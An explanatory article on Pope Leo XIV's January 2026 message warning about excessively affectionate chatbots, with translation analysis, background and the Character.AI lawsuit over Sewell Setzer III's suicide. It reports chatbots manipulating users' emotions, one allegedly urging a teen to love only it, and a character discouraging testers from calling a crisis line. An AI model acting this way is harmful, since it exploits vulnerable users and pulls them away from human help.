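# Pope Leo XIV's January 2026 warning about affectionate chatbots

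## What is the message, and what kind of chatbot does it concern?

On 24 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV published a message on artificial intelligence and human communication under the English title *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*. He wrote it for the World Day of Social Communications, a yearly Catholic observance devoted to the media. Much of the text covers familiar concerns about AI, such as disinformation, bias and the power of a few companies. More unusually, Leo also warns that chatbots, programs that converse with people in everyday language, can gain a hold over their users' emotions by being overly affectionate and always available. He adds that regulation can protect people from becoming attached to them.

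Leo, born Robert Francis Prevost in Chicago in 1955, earned a degree in mathematics before joining the Order of Saint Augustine. He spent many years in Peru, first as a missionary and later as bishop of Chiclayo. The cardinals elected him pope on 8 May 2025, and according to the Vatican's *Biography of the Holy Father Leo XIV* he is the first pope from the United States.

Pope Leo brought up AI in his first formal address to the cardinals, on 10 May 2025, two days after his election. He said he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose letter *Rerum Novarum* (1891) dealt with the social effects of the first great industrial revolution. He told the cardinals that the Church now faced another industrial revolution, along with developments in AI that challenge "human dignity, justice and labor", as the US bishops' conference (USCCB) reported in *Pope Leo* (2025). His first encyclical,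 a formal teaching letter, is also about AI. He signed the *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican released it ten days later.

### World Communications Day and its dates

The observance goes back to the Second Vatican Council, an assembly of the world's Catholic bishops held from 1962 to 1965. In its decree on the mass media, *Inter Mirifica* (1963), the Council asked every diocese to hold an annual day for Catholics to learn about their responsibilities towards the media, pray, and give money for the Church's work in the field. The bishops were thinking of the press, cinema, radio and television. That list has dated more than their worry that a medium can influence unprepared people so strongly that they scarcely notice the influence, let alone control or reject it.

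The decree does not mention a papal message. That custom began with the first observance, on 7 May 1967, for which Paul VI (1967) wrote his *Message of the Holy Father for the World Social Communications Day*. By 2025 there were 59 messages. According to Carol Glatz (2025), in *World Communications Day 2025*, the early ones dealt with television, cinema, audio cassettes and video, and all of them aim to point out the damage that fast changes in communications can do and to look for good uses of the new tools. A papal text about chatbots is therefore less unusual than it may seem to an outsider.

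Leo released his message on 24 January 2026 for World Communications Day, which fell on 17 May that year. Most countries celebrate the day on the Sunday before Pentecost, which is seven weeks after Easter. Popes traditionally publish the message on the feast of Saint Francis de Sales, the patron of writers and journalists. *World Communications Day INFO* (2025) explains that the early release gives bishops and dioceses time to prepare their own materials.

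The Vatican's communications department had already announced the theme on 29 September 2025, in the press release *Theme for the 60th World Day of Social Communications 2026* (2025). The department listed misleading content, bias, overreliance and concentrated control among the risks, and noted that AI can invade people's privacy and intimacy. It did not mention affectionate chatbots, a topic that first appeared in the January message.

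Independent Catholic News reported in *Pope Leo* (2026) that on 17 May itself Leo spoke about the day only in general terms, after the midday prayer in St Peter's Square, encouraging forms of communication that respect "the truth of the human person". He was more pointed on 22 May, when he spoke to scholars in Rome for a conference on the message. In *Audience with participants in the International Conference "Preserving Human Voices and Faces"*, Leo XIV (2026) deplored the damage done "when chatbots and other technologies exploit our need for human relationships" and referred his listeners to what he had written in January. The encyclical followed three days later, so a news story from that May about the pope and AI may concern the January message, the address or the encyclical.

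### What weight it carries

Catholics do not owe every papal text the same assent. Under the Church's legal code, the *Code of Canon Law*, a pope teaches infallibly only when he proclaims "by definitive act" that the faithful must hold a doctrine of faith or morals. Popes rarely do this. The most often cited cases, according to the canon lawyer David P. Long in *What Binds Us* (2025), are two doctrines about Mary, from 1854 and 1950. For other doctrine that a pope teaches with his official authority, the code requires "a religious submission of the intellect and will". Long describes this as a real inner compliance, in proportion to the kind of teaching, its roots in earlier doctrine, and how popes have proposed it and how often.

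Encyclicals normally belong to this ordinary teaching. In *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?* (2026), a guide for the Catholic broadcaster EWTN's news service, Ishmael Adibuah explains that encyclicals are seldom if ever infallible, but they are more than a pope's opinions, and Catholics cite them as important sources of doctrine.

A World Communications Day message ranks below an encyclical, but how far below is hard to say because the available rankings are commentators' guides that disagree with one another. EWTN puts the *motu proprio*, a document that a pope issues on his own initiative, usually to change Church law, at the top of its list, while the Catholic news site InfoVaticana puts it fifth in *What types of pontifical documents are there?* (2025). *A Very Short Guide to Understanding the Scope, Purpose, and Doctrinal Weight*, a guide to papal documents in the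 *Church Life Journal*, cautions that many texts fit more than one category. There is less dispute about messages. InfoVaticana places them below encyclicals, and Adibuah groups "special messages" with speeches and homilies.

Long holds that homilies, audiences and interviews do not normally impose any doctrinal obligation unless the pope clearly intends to teach with authority. He does not discuss the yearly messages by name, but a text that a pope prepares, signs and publishes in several languages for the whole Church is much more deliberate than a remark to reporters. The January message therefore probably carries more authority than an interview and less than an encyclical. Long also treats repetition across formal settings as a possible sign that a pope means to teach authoritatively, so Leo's return to the subject in May has some significance.

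Long's distinction between doctrine and prudential judgment helps readers weigh the chatbot passage. A prudential judgment is a pope's assessment of some social, scientific or political state of affairs, which Catholics should consider with respect but need not treat as permanent teaching. The January message contains both doctrine and prudential judgment, often side by side. It includes the doctrine that God made human beings in his image, along with the judgments that chatbots are good at persuading people without their noticing and that regulation can prevent emotional attachment. Research can support or undermine these judgments, and a Catholic who doubts them on the evidence is not rejecting the faith.

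The message changes no Church rule and binds no government. Leo has other instruments for changing rules. Adibuah notes that in November 2025 Leo issued a motu proprio allowing people who are not cardinals to head the administration of Vatican City. In the January message, Leo does write that responsibility is "required" of national legislators and supranational regulators, but this is a moral demand, and its effect depends on whether lawmakers, many of them not Catholic, find his reasons persuasive.

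### The parts of the text

The Vatican's press bulletin of 24 January, *Custodire voci e volti umani* (2026), contains Leo's Italian original and translations into French, English, German and Polish. The text has an untitled opening and three parts with headings. The English version has 29 paragraphs, two of which deal mainly with simulated relationships.

Leo begins with two words for a person, the Greek *prósōpon*, which means "face", and the Latin *persona*, which he connects with sound and so with the voice. Faces and voices are sacred, he writes, because God gave them to human beings when he created them in his own image and called them into conversation with himself. Leo argues that by simulating faces and voices, as well as wisdom, empathy and friendship, AI systems interfere with the supply of information and also encroach on relationships between people. He calls the challenge "not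 technological, but anthropological", meaning that it concerns what human beings are and should become more than what the machines can do.

Under the heading "Do not renounce your ability to think", Leo writes that social media algorithms built to hold attention reward quick emotion and penalise reflection, and that people have since also come to rely uncritically on AI as an all-knowing "friend" and "oracle". He accepts that AI can help with communication tasks, but fears that people who let it think for them will lose the capacity to think, and that anonymous products will replace much of the creative work people now do. He compares this to burying one's talents, an allusion to a parable in the Gospel of Matthew.

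The chatbot passage comes at the start of the next part, "To be or to pretend to be: simulating relationships and reality". Leo first discusses automated accounts that pass for people on social media, then chatbots and the feelings they imitate, and then what happens when people substitute AI systems for other people. The remaining three paragraphs turn from relationships to bias in AI models, fabricated images and voices, and false statements that the systems present as knowledge, which Leo thinks are more dangerous at a time when on-the-spot reporting is in crisis.

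In the last and longest part, "A possible alliance", Leo says what he wants done. He objects to a handful of companies controlling these systems, though he writes that the task is "not to stop digital innovation, but rather to guide it", so that people can make these tools their allies. He wants the alliance to rest on responsibility, cooperation and education. Under responsibility, he addresses the heads of online platforms, AI developers, lawmakers and media companies in turn, and the sentence about regulation and emotional attachment is in the paragraph for lawmakers. Education, for him, includes teaching people of all ages how AI works, and he specifically mentions older and marginalised people.

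Early coverage, like the message itself, gave affectionate chatbots little space. A Catholic News Service report, which the USCCB published as *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026), led with creativity and critical thinking and mentioned the chatbots in a single sentence well down the page. Someone who reads only the quoted warning could easily think it was the subject of the whole message.

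### The chatbots in question

Leo specifies that he means chatbots based on large language models. A large language model is a program that learns to produce language by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in large amounts of text, while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and keep to a certain manner. It answers a user by generating a reply piece by piece, in the same way it made predictions in training. Older chatbots picked their lines from a script, but nobody writes a large language model's replies in advance, so the same model can correct a spreadsheet and discuss a divorce.

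A companion chatbot is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. Some apps, including Replika and Character.AI, which are among the best known, mainly offer companionship or conversation with a character. The user picks or invents a character, may give it a name and a temperament, and returns to it day after day. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have a much wider purpose, and most people use them to get something written, explained or looked up. Some of those people also tell the assistant about their loneliness or their quarrels. Someone who does this every evening is using the assistant as a companion, even if its maker did not intend that use.

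How one reads the warning depends on whether the chatbot is a companion app or a general assistant. Affection is a large part of why people use a dedicated companion app, whereas a general assistant is warm while helping with something else, and the user may never have asked for that warmth. A rule that applied only to products marketed as companions would not cover general assistants.

Leo does not distinguish between companion apps and general assistants, and he names no product. He comes closest to naming anyone when he remarks that the founders of the few dominant companies had recently appeared as creators of the "Person of the Year 2025", a reference to *Time* magazine's choice of the architects of AI. He describes chatbots that imitate feelings and are always within reach, which fits a general assistant on a phone as well as a romantic companion. The all-knowing "friend" he describes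 earlier, a source of information and advice on everything, resembles the assistant more. It would therefore be too narrow to read the passage as a complaint about companion apps alone.

Another recurring term in the message is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, intentions or personality to something that is not human, or designing the thing so that people will do so. A driver who pleads with a car on a cold morning does this without any encouragement from the manufacturer, whereas a chatbot that greets its user with "I missed you" is designed to invite it. Leo is mostly concerned with the second kind. He allows that it can be entertaining but considers it deceptive, especially for the most vulnerable. He hopes education will help people resist what he calls the "anthropomorphizing tendencies of AI systems" and treat the systems as tools.

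## What exactly did the Pope write about affectionate chatbots?

Leo's warning about affectionate chatbots ends a six-sentence paragraph that moves from fake social media accounts to people's innermost feelings. He cites no research in the paragraph. The only footnote in the January message refers to Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, on the creation of human beings.

### From fake accounts to covert persuasion

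In the official English translation, Leo XIV begins by saying that people scrolling through their feeds find it "increasingly difficult" to tell whether they are dealing with other human beings, "bots" or "virtual influencers". Bots here are accounts run by software, and virtual influencers are invented personalities, usually with computer-generated faces, that attract followers as celebrities do. Leo writes that such accounts sway public debate and individual decisions through "less-than-transparent interventions".

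So far, the problem is that people mistake a program for a person. That is less likely with a chatbot, since people who open ChatGPT or Replika generally know that a program will answer them. In the third sentence, Leo instead warns that chatbots based on large language models are proving "surprisingly effective at covert persuasion", meaning influence on a person's views or choices that the person does not notice or was not told about. The Italian sentence opens with *soprattutto* ("above all"), presenting chatbots as the worst case of a wider problem, but the English translation omits the word.

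His Italian phrase for covert persuasion, *persuasione occulta*, has a history in arguments about advertising. The Italian magazine Doppiozero traces the idea to *I persuasori occulti*, the Italian edition of a 1957 bestseller by the American journalist Vance Packard. According to the encyclopedia article *Hidden Persuaders*, Packard popularized the worry that advertisers were manipulating people's subconscious desires. Leo does not mention Packard and may have just used a stock phrase, but it would remind many Italian readers of salesmen.

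Leo attributes this persuasive power to "continuous optimization of personalized interaction". Optimising something means repeatedly adjusting it to raise a score, but Leo does not say what the score is or who makes the adjustments. The phrase could describe two different processes, though only the second is optimisation in the strict sense. First, within a conversation, a chatbot generates each reply from what the user has already written, so the replies grow more personal although the underlying model stays the same. Second, over months, a company can retrain the model on users' reactions so that later versions please people more.

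### How a program simulates a relationship

In the fourth sentence, the Pope writes that the "dialogic, adaptive, mimetic structure" of language models enables them to imitate human feelings "and thus" simulate a relationship. "Dialogic" means that the program works through conversation. "Adaptive" means that its replies change to suit the user. "Mimetic" means that it imitates the ways people express themselves.

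Other media have only some of these features. A novel can imitate grief but cannot answer a reader's questions about it, and a music service adapts to its listener without holding a conversation. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day at work gets a reply that sounds like a sympathetic friend talking about that particular day. This is presumably why Leo thinks the three features together simulate a relationship, not just emotion.

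When Leo writes "imitate", he implies that the program feels nothing. He doesn't argue for this in January, though his quotation marks around "affectionate" suggest it too. In the encyclical he says it explicitly, writing that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" and do not know from within what friendship means, according to the National Catholic Reporter. He can hold this view without denying that the user's feelings are real.

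In the fifth sentence, Leo concedes that this anthropomorphism can be entertaining, or in the Italian "even" entertaining, but calls it deceptive, "particularly for the most vulnerable". He does not specify how it deceives users who know that they are talking to a program. They may come to believe, falsely, that it cares about them. Or they may know that it does not care and still respond as if it did, much as people cry at films, though many would hesitate to call that deception.

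He also does not say who the most vulnerable are. In his address of 22 May, Leo XIV was especially concerned about how AI and digital technology may affect the development and spiritual wellbeing of children and young people. In the January message, he also writes that rapid technological change leaves older and marginalised people feeling powerless, but he does not mention them as chatbot users. He does not name lonely or mentally ill adults, though both would seem obvious candidates.

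### Hidden architects and the sphere of intimacy

In the sixth sentence, Leo warns that chatbots that are excessively "affectionate" and always within reach "can become hidden architects of our emotional states". In this way, he writes, they can "invade and occupy" a person's "sphere of intimacy".

Leo combines two conditions, affection and constant availability. An affectionate friend is not always available, and a search engine shows no affection. He does not say whether either condition would be enough alone. "Excessively" implies that less warmth would be acceptable, though he does not say how much, and "can become" means he is warning about a possibility.

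This claim differs from the earlier one about persuasion because a chatbot could affect someone's "emotional states", meaning their moods and feelings, without changing any of their opinions. "Hidden" suggests that the user does not notice this. "Architects" is harder to interpret because an architect works to a plan, and a chatbot can affect someone's mood without anyone having planned it.

The Italian *sfera dell'intimità* is broader than the English "sphere of intimacy", which may suggest sex or romance. Larousse's Italian–English dictionary translates *intimità* first as "privacy" and second as "intimacy", in the sense of closeness. The Vatican's German translation uses *Intimsphäre*, which Larousse translates into Italian as *intimità*. But Leo cannot mean privacy alone, because later in the message he writes that deepfakes, fabricated images or recordings of real people, violate people's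 "privacy and intimacy", as if these were two things.

*Intimità* (2025), from a safeguarding glossary by the Diocesi di Brescia in Italy, derives the word from the Latin *intimus*, "innermost", and describes intimacy as making known what is innermost. People have to be in touch with their own inner life before they can risk revealing it to someone else. On this understanding, the sphere of intimacy includes the thoughts and feelings that people show to very few others, and the relationships in which they show them. A chatbot could enter that sphere because the user tells it things that they tell nobody else, even without romance or a leak of personal data.

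Leo then uses the verbs "invade" and "occupy", which together describe entering where one has no right to be and staying there. He had already used the Italian *invadere* near the start of the message, where he writes that AI systems invade the deepest level of communication, the relationship between human persons. The official English version translates this earlier use as "encroach upon", which hides the connection. In Italian, the chatbot sentence is recognisably a particular case of his opening charge.

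### What the translators changed

In the Italian original, published in the Vatican bulletin, Leo writes of *i chatbot resi eccessivamente "affettuosi"*, literally "the chatbots made excessively 'affectionate'". The official English translator dropped "made" and turned the description into a statement about chatbots in general. Christopher Lamb's CNN report, *Pope Leo warns of ‘overly affectionate’ AI chatbots*, is closer to the Italian.

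| Version | Wording | Chatbots it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Italian original | *i chatbot resi eccessivamente "affettuosi"* (made excessively affectionate) | Those made that way |
| French | *rendus excessivement "affectueux"* (made excessively affectionate) | Those made that way |
| German | *Chatbots, die übermäßig "liebevoll" … sind* (that are excessively loving) | Most naturally, those that are that way |
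| Polish | *chatboty – uczynione nadmiernie "afektowanymi"* (made excessively "affected") | Unclear |
| Official English | "chatbots are excessively 'affectionate'" | All chatbots |
| CNN, by Lamb | "chatbots that are made overly 'affectionate'" | Those made that way |

The German translator also omits "made" but keeps a relative clause, "chatbots that are". The clause reads most naturally as limiting the claim, though the commas around it don't confirm this, because German puts commas around every relative clause. The Polish translator keeps "made" but sets the phrase between dashes, like an aside about chatbots in general, and uses a word that suggests an affected manner more than affection. Outside the bulletin, a Portuguese text from Opus Dei, a Catholic organisation, keeps "made" (*tornados*). A Spanish text on a Cuban Church website, Leo XIV's *Mensaje de la 60 Jornada Mundial de las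 Comunicaciones Sociales* (2026), has simply "the excessively 'affectionate' chatbots", which still limits the claim.

The English translator may have been trying to fix a grammar problem. The Italian sentence begins with *Perché* ("because") and explains why the imitation of feelings, mentioned in the previous sentence, is deceptive: chatbots made this way can become hidden architects of our emotions. Translated word for word, it is a fragment in English, which is how CNN printed it. The official English version is a complete sentence, but "because" now explains how chatbots become hidden architects, and their excessive affection is presented as an established fact.

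In the Italian, Leo criticises the choice to design certain chatbots to be excessively affectionate, so his criticism doesn't apply to a curt program that changes train bookings. Readers of the official English will reasonably conclude that he thinks all chatbots are excessively affectionate, or at least all those based on large language models. A single unfriendly chatbot would refute that claim, and it gives developers who want to follow his advice very little guidance.

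The Italian deserves more weight because it is the original, and the rest of what Leo wrote supports it. He asks developers to be open about their "design principles", which makes sense if the problem is how they design chatbots. In the May address he again made the damage conditional, saying it occurs "when" chatbots exploit the need for relationships.

The translator made similar changes in the next paragraph, where Leo argues that people who replace human company with AI surround themselves with mirrors. He describes AI systems "trained" (*addestrate*) to catalogue our thoughts, but the official English drops the word "trained". It also changes "We let ourselves be robbed" of the chance to meet other people to "We are thus robbed", which removes the users' share of the responsibility. The Italian paragraph ends with the need to accept *alterità*, the otherness of another person, which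 the English translates as "embracing others", a phrase that sounds like advice to be friendly.

### What the press added

Several English versions circulated within days, so quotations of the same sentence differ. The National Catholic Register printed a text translated from the Polish, which has chatbots "made excessively 'affected'". The Catholic news site Exaudi published another as Leo XIV's *World Communications Day* (2026), which begins the sentence with "Overly 'affectionate' chatbots". It was probably translated from the Spanish, since it is signed "LEON XIV". The Italian Catholic news agency AgenSIR stayed close to the original in its English report and kept "made". "Overly", the word in CNN's headline, means much the same as "excessively" but does not appear in the official translation, so readers who search the Vatican's text for the famous phrase will not find it.

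Some writers repeated the broader English claim. Religion Unplugged's *Pope Leo Tackles Bots, Belief And Faith In The Digital Age* quotes the official sentence, and IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo XIV Fears Our Love for AI Will Leave Us Starving* attributes to him the view that chatbots in general are always available and appear remarkably affectionate. Glatz (2026), in *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI*, avoids that generalisation by writing that language models can "appear 'affectionate'", but she doesn't mention that the affection is excessive or that people design it to be so.

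The reporters paraphrased his sentence on regulation more loosely. Lamb writes that Leo urged regulation to prevent "serious emotional bonds" between people and their AI companions. B2B News' *Pope Leo XIV flags dangers of emotive AI chatbots* (2026) calls the bonds "deep". Leo wrote only of *un legame emotivo con i chatbot*, "an emotional bond with chatbots", without specifying its strength or mentioning companions. The news versions therefore make him sound more moderate than he was, because his wording could cover a mild fondness for a general assistant and theirs would not.

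The American radio station WIBC went further and reported that Leo wanted safeguards against "emotional, deceptive, or manipulative relationships" with chatbots. In the message, "manipulative" and "misleading" describe content that regulation should keep from spreading. Leo does call the imitation of feelings deceptive, but the station merged two separate aims of regulation into one.

### The other architects

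Leo uses "architects" once more in the last part of the message, where he mentions the founders of the few dominant companies and the "Person of the Year 2025".

That second use comes from *Time* magazine, which had named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year on 11 December 2025, about six weeks before the message. *Time names 'Architects of AI' as its 2025 Person of the Year* (Catalini, 2025) reports that the magazine chose to honour the people who "imagined, designed, and built AI" rather than the technology. One cover showed eight technology leaders sitting on a steel beam, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Leo had also been considered a contender for the title. His wording is slightly muddled, since he calls the architects the creators of the Person of the Year, when *Time* gave the title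 to the architects themselves.

Read together, the two passages give some support to the idea that the founders are the real hidden architects of people's emotions. Leo worries in both about influence that people do not notice, and in the second he writes that a few companies control systems capable of "subtly influencing behavior". He also treats excessive affection as something people build into chatbots, and these companies build many of them.

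But Leo never connects the two uses of "architects". The first refers to chatbots and the second to people, whose title came from a magazine. He does not accuse any founder of setting out to control users' moods, and his stated worry about the companies is the concentration of power. The German translation uses *Gestalter* ("shapers") for the chatbots and *Architekten* for the founders, so the translator evidently saw no link worth preserving. Leo may have repeated the word deliberately, but the repetition is too little evidence to attribute that accusation to him.

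### Which of these claims can research test?

Most of the paragraph consists of claims about what chatbots do to people, and researchers can test these much as they would test claims about a medicine or an advertisement:

- People find it increasingly hard to tell automated accounts from human ones. Researchers can show volunteers both kinds and count the mistakes, although "increasingly" calls for comparable tests from different years.
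- Automated accounts influence public debates and people's choices. This is harder to establish, because it requires some idea of what people would have thought or done without them.
- Chatbots are effective at covert persuasion, and personalisation is the reason. A study would have to find that people changed their minds, that they did not notice the influence, and that tailored conversations worked better than untailored ones. Evidence that chatbots persuade people who know what is going on supports only part of the claim.
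- Imitated feelings mislead users, and vulnerable people most of all. Researchers can ask users what they believe about a chatbot's feelings and compare groups, once they have decided whom to count as vulnerable.
- Affection and constant availability together let chatbots shape emotional states. The obvious experiment assigns people at random to a warm or a neutral chatbot, with limited or unlimited access, and follows their moods for several weeks. To test "hidden", it would also have to ask them what they had noticed.
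- Chatbots occupy a place in people's intimate lives. Researchers can record whom people confide in, and how much time they spend with others, before and after they take up a chatbot.

Experiments of this kind cannot settle whether chatbots feel anything, whether an exchange in which only one side feels anything counts as a relationship, or whether friendship requires another person who is different from oneself, as Leo believes. These questions are philosophical and, for Leo, partly religious.

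Several of his words mix fact with judgment. Researchers might find the level of warmth at which users begin to see less of their friends, but calling that level excessive also requires judging that the loss outweighs any comfort the users gained. "Invade" is even harder to apply, because users open the app themselves and choose what to tell it. Whether the word fits depends on how well they understood what they were agreeing to, and researchers can at least ask them about that.

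## What led him to write it?

Leo XIV does not explain in the January message what prompted the passage on chatbots. Most of its ideas already appear in a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, a few months before his election. He then spoke about AI and young people several times during 2025. In November he met Megan Garcia, an American whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. There is little evidence that this meeting prompted the warning.

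### What the Vatican had already written

The earlier document is *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note comparing artificial and human intelligence. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published it on 28 January 2025. Pope Francis approved it, according to the American Catholic magazine Commonweal.

Eight of its paragraphs (56 to 63) deal with human relationships. The two departments write that AI now imitates human work so well that people can no longer assume they know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. The departments insist that AI is "a tool, not a person" and partly blame the language of people who work with it for blurring the difference. Tornielli (2025) went further in *AI*, a commentary in the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano, objecting to the name "artificial intelligence" itself on the grounds that the machine cannot think.

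The departments also fear that children who get used to chatbots will treat other people in the same "transactional" manner and see their teachers as mere dispensers of information. A year after the note, Leo's concern is almost the reverse, that chatbots are too warm.

The departments state categorically that AI systems can simulate empathetic responses but cannot experience empathy. In their view, emotions involve the whole person, including the body, and cannot be reduced to facial expressions or to phrases produced in response to a prompt. Real empathy also requires someone to recognise that another person is unique, to "welcome their otherness", and to understand even their silences.

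*Antiqua et Nova* concludes from this that nobody should ever misrepresent AI as a person. It calls doing so for fraud a grave ethical violation and considers it immoral to use AI to deceive people in education or in relationships, including sexual ones.

The last of the eight paragraphs is about companionship. The departments acknowledge that some people have turned to AI for deep relationships, simple company or "even emotional bonds". They don't condemn these people, and they accept that AI can do good if it helps people connect with one another. But they warn that anyone who replaces God and other people with technology risks ending up with "a lifeless image". Both Bible passages they cite here are about idol worship.

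Leo's January message makes its argument in much the same order as the note, starting with the difficulty of telling people from programs and ending with the loss of contact with anyone different from oneself. The message does not cite the note, but Leo had cited it three times in another message the previous June, so he knew it, and it is the most likely source for the outline of his argument.

The note does not account for all of Leo's warning. Its paragraphs on relationships never mention excessive affection, constant availability or whether chatbots persuade people covertly. Elsewhere it warns of "forms of control as subtle as they are invasive", but that passage is about the few companies that dominate AI. The paragraphs on relationships mostly discuss how people describe AI and what they use it for. Leo also objects to how companies make the product.

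Francis had also devoted his 2024 World Communications Day message to AI, and in June that year he spoke about it to the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies. Leo later quoted his remarks to the G7 that AI is "above all else a tool" and that societies are losing, or at least losing sight of, "the sense of what is human". The second remark is close to Leo's claim in January that the challenge is anthropological, not technological.

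### Leo's statements before November 2025

The June text that cites the note is Leo XIV's (2025) *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference*, addressed to a conference on AI, ethics and corporate governance held in Rome on 19 and 20 June 2025. In it, he expressed concern about what AI may do to the "intellectual and neurological development" of children and young people. He wrote that no generation has had such quick access to information, but that access to data is not intelligence, and that the young need help from older generations to turn truth into mature decisions. He did not mention chatbots or children's friendships.

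In July 2025, a message sent in Leo's name to the AI for Good summit in Geneva stated that AI cannot replace people in moral judgment or "in the creation of authentic relationships" (Vatican City State, *Message from His Holiness Leo XIV to the AI for Good*, 2025). Catholic News Service (2025) reported that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, wrote the message on the Pope's behalf, so it is weaker evidence of Leo's own thinking than one Leo signed himself. But Leo made a similar point in person later that month, when he urged a gathering of Catholic influencers to make sure human relations did not suffer as AI spread (AP, 2025).

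He also turned down a proposal to create an AI version of him so that people could have a virtual audience with the Pope. Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* reported that the idea more or less horrified him. He told an interviewer that if anybody should not have an avatar, "the pope is high on the list".

A court case in Florida provides an example of a chatbot that shows its user too much affection, a problem none of these statements addresses.

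### Sewell Setzer III and his mother's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had used Character.AI for nearly ten months, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Meets Catholic Mother Who Lost Son to AI Chatbot*, which the blog Clerical Whispers (2025) reposted. One of the characters he talked to was modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*.

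His parents controlled the passcodes on his phone, checked it regularly and talked to him about predators. When his mother asked who he was texting, he would say he was just chatting with an AI, which she took to mean something like a video game character. She read the conversations after his death, and told the Register that the chatbot had asked him to promise not to love any other girl and that "in his 14-year-old mind, he was in love".

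Garcia filed a lawsuit in a federal court in Florida in October 2024 against the company behind Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Google had agreed a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the company that year and rehired both founders, according to Dawn (2026). Garcia alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. According to Harrison Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026), she also argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the platform had caused his breakdown and death. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026) also reports her allegation that the chatbot had encouraged him shortly before he died.

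These claims never went to trial. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, describes the agreements as "in principle". The filings did not disclose the terms, which judges still had to approve (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026).

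The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In October, CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) still said only that the company had "agreed to settle" five cases, including hers.

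Setzer's long use of the chatbot, their intimate conversations and his death are on record or consistently reported. The claim that the chatbot caused his death is still an allegation. JURIST notes that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. No court has decided how much the conversations contributed to his death or whether the companies were liable.

### What Character.AI changed

Character.AI originally presented its service as safe for anyone 13 or older. Shortly after Garcia sued, reporters at the technology site Futurism tested it and found many characters devoted to suicide, some of them advertised as offering support. In one test, Harrison Dupré writes, a character responded as though offended when the reporters said they wanted human help, and discouraged them from calling a crisis line. The test is not evidence about Setzer's own conversations, but it does show that a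 character on the platform could present itself as a rival to human help.

The company later added pop-up messages directing users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it announced a much bigger change, which took effect on 25 November. According to CNN, minors could no longer hold back-and-forth conversations with the characters, though they could still create one-time stories or videos. The Register described this less exactly, as barring users under 18 from the platform.

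That distinction matters because the attachment Garcia described grew over months of conversation, and a single story gives it much less opportunity to develop. Garcia welcomed the change but pointed out that it depended on how the company would determine users' ages. It also changed nothing for adults, whom Leo's warning covers too.

It is uncertain whether the limits will last. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Two days later, 40 state attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale. They alleged that chatbots on the platform had posed as licensed professionals and exposed young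 users to sexualised conduct, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

On 2 December Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the app's buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company valued the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and its chief executive said the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards. State regulators are still resisting the sale ahead of a court hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale includes 21 million user accounts.

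### Garcia in Rome

Garcia, who is Catholic, was following Leo before she met him. She testified to the US Senate on 16 September 2025, and a week later Rome Reports' *Mother of teen urged to suicide by AI bot finds strength* (2025) described her as drawing strength from Leo's message.

Garcia went to Rome in November for two events. One was the Builders AI Forum, a meeting of Catholic technologists, investors and scholars at the Pontifical Gregorian University on 6 and 7 November. Garcia spoke there, and an MIT researcher, Jose J. Pacheco, nearly broke down as he retold her story, according to Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV calls on Catholics to lead in ethical AI development* (2025). Leo did not attend but sent a message, which a priest read aloud on 7 November.

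In the published quotations from that message, Leo discusses building AI that serves people and spreads the faith, but does not mention companion chatbots. He does say that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity". If he believed that in November, it makes sense that the Italian text of his January warning objects to chatbots *made* excessively affectionate, rather than to all chatbots.

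The forum's sponsor, Longbeard, makes a chatbot called Magisterium AI, which answers questions about Catholic teaching, so the forum was hardly hostile to chatbots. But one of the organisers, Matthew Sanders, worried about what happens to the people who use it. In Catholic News Service's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* (2025), he asks how to "off-ramp" them into a real community.

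The second event was a conference on the dignity of children and adolescents in the age of AI, sponsored by Telefono Azzurro, an Italian children's helpline. Leo received the participants at the Vatican on 13 November, and the Italian news agency 9colonne listed Garcia among them. In *Audience with participants in the Conference "The Dignity of Children and Adolescents"*, Leo XIV (2025) said that minors are "particularly vulnerable to manipulation through AI algorithms", which can influence their decisions and preferences.

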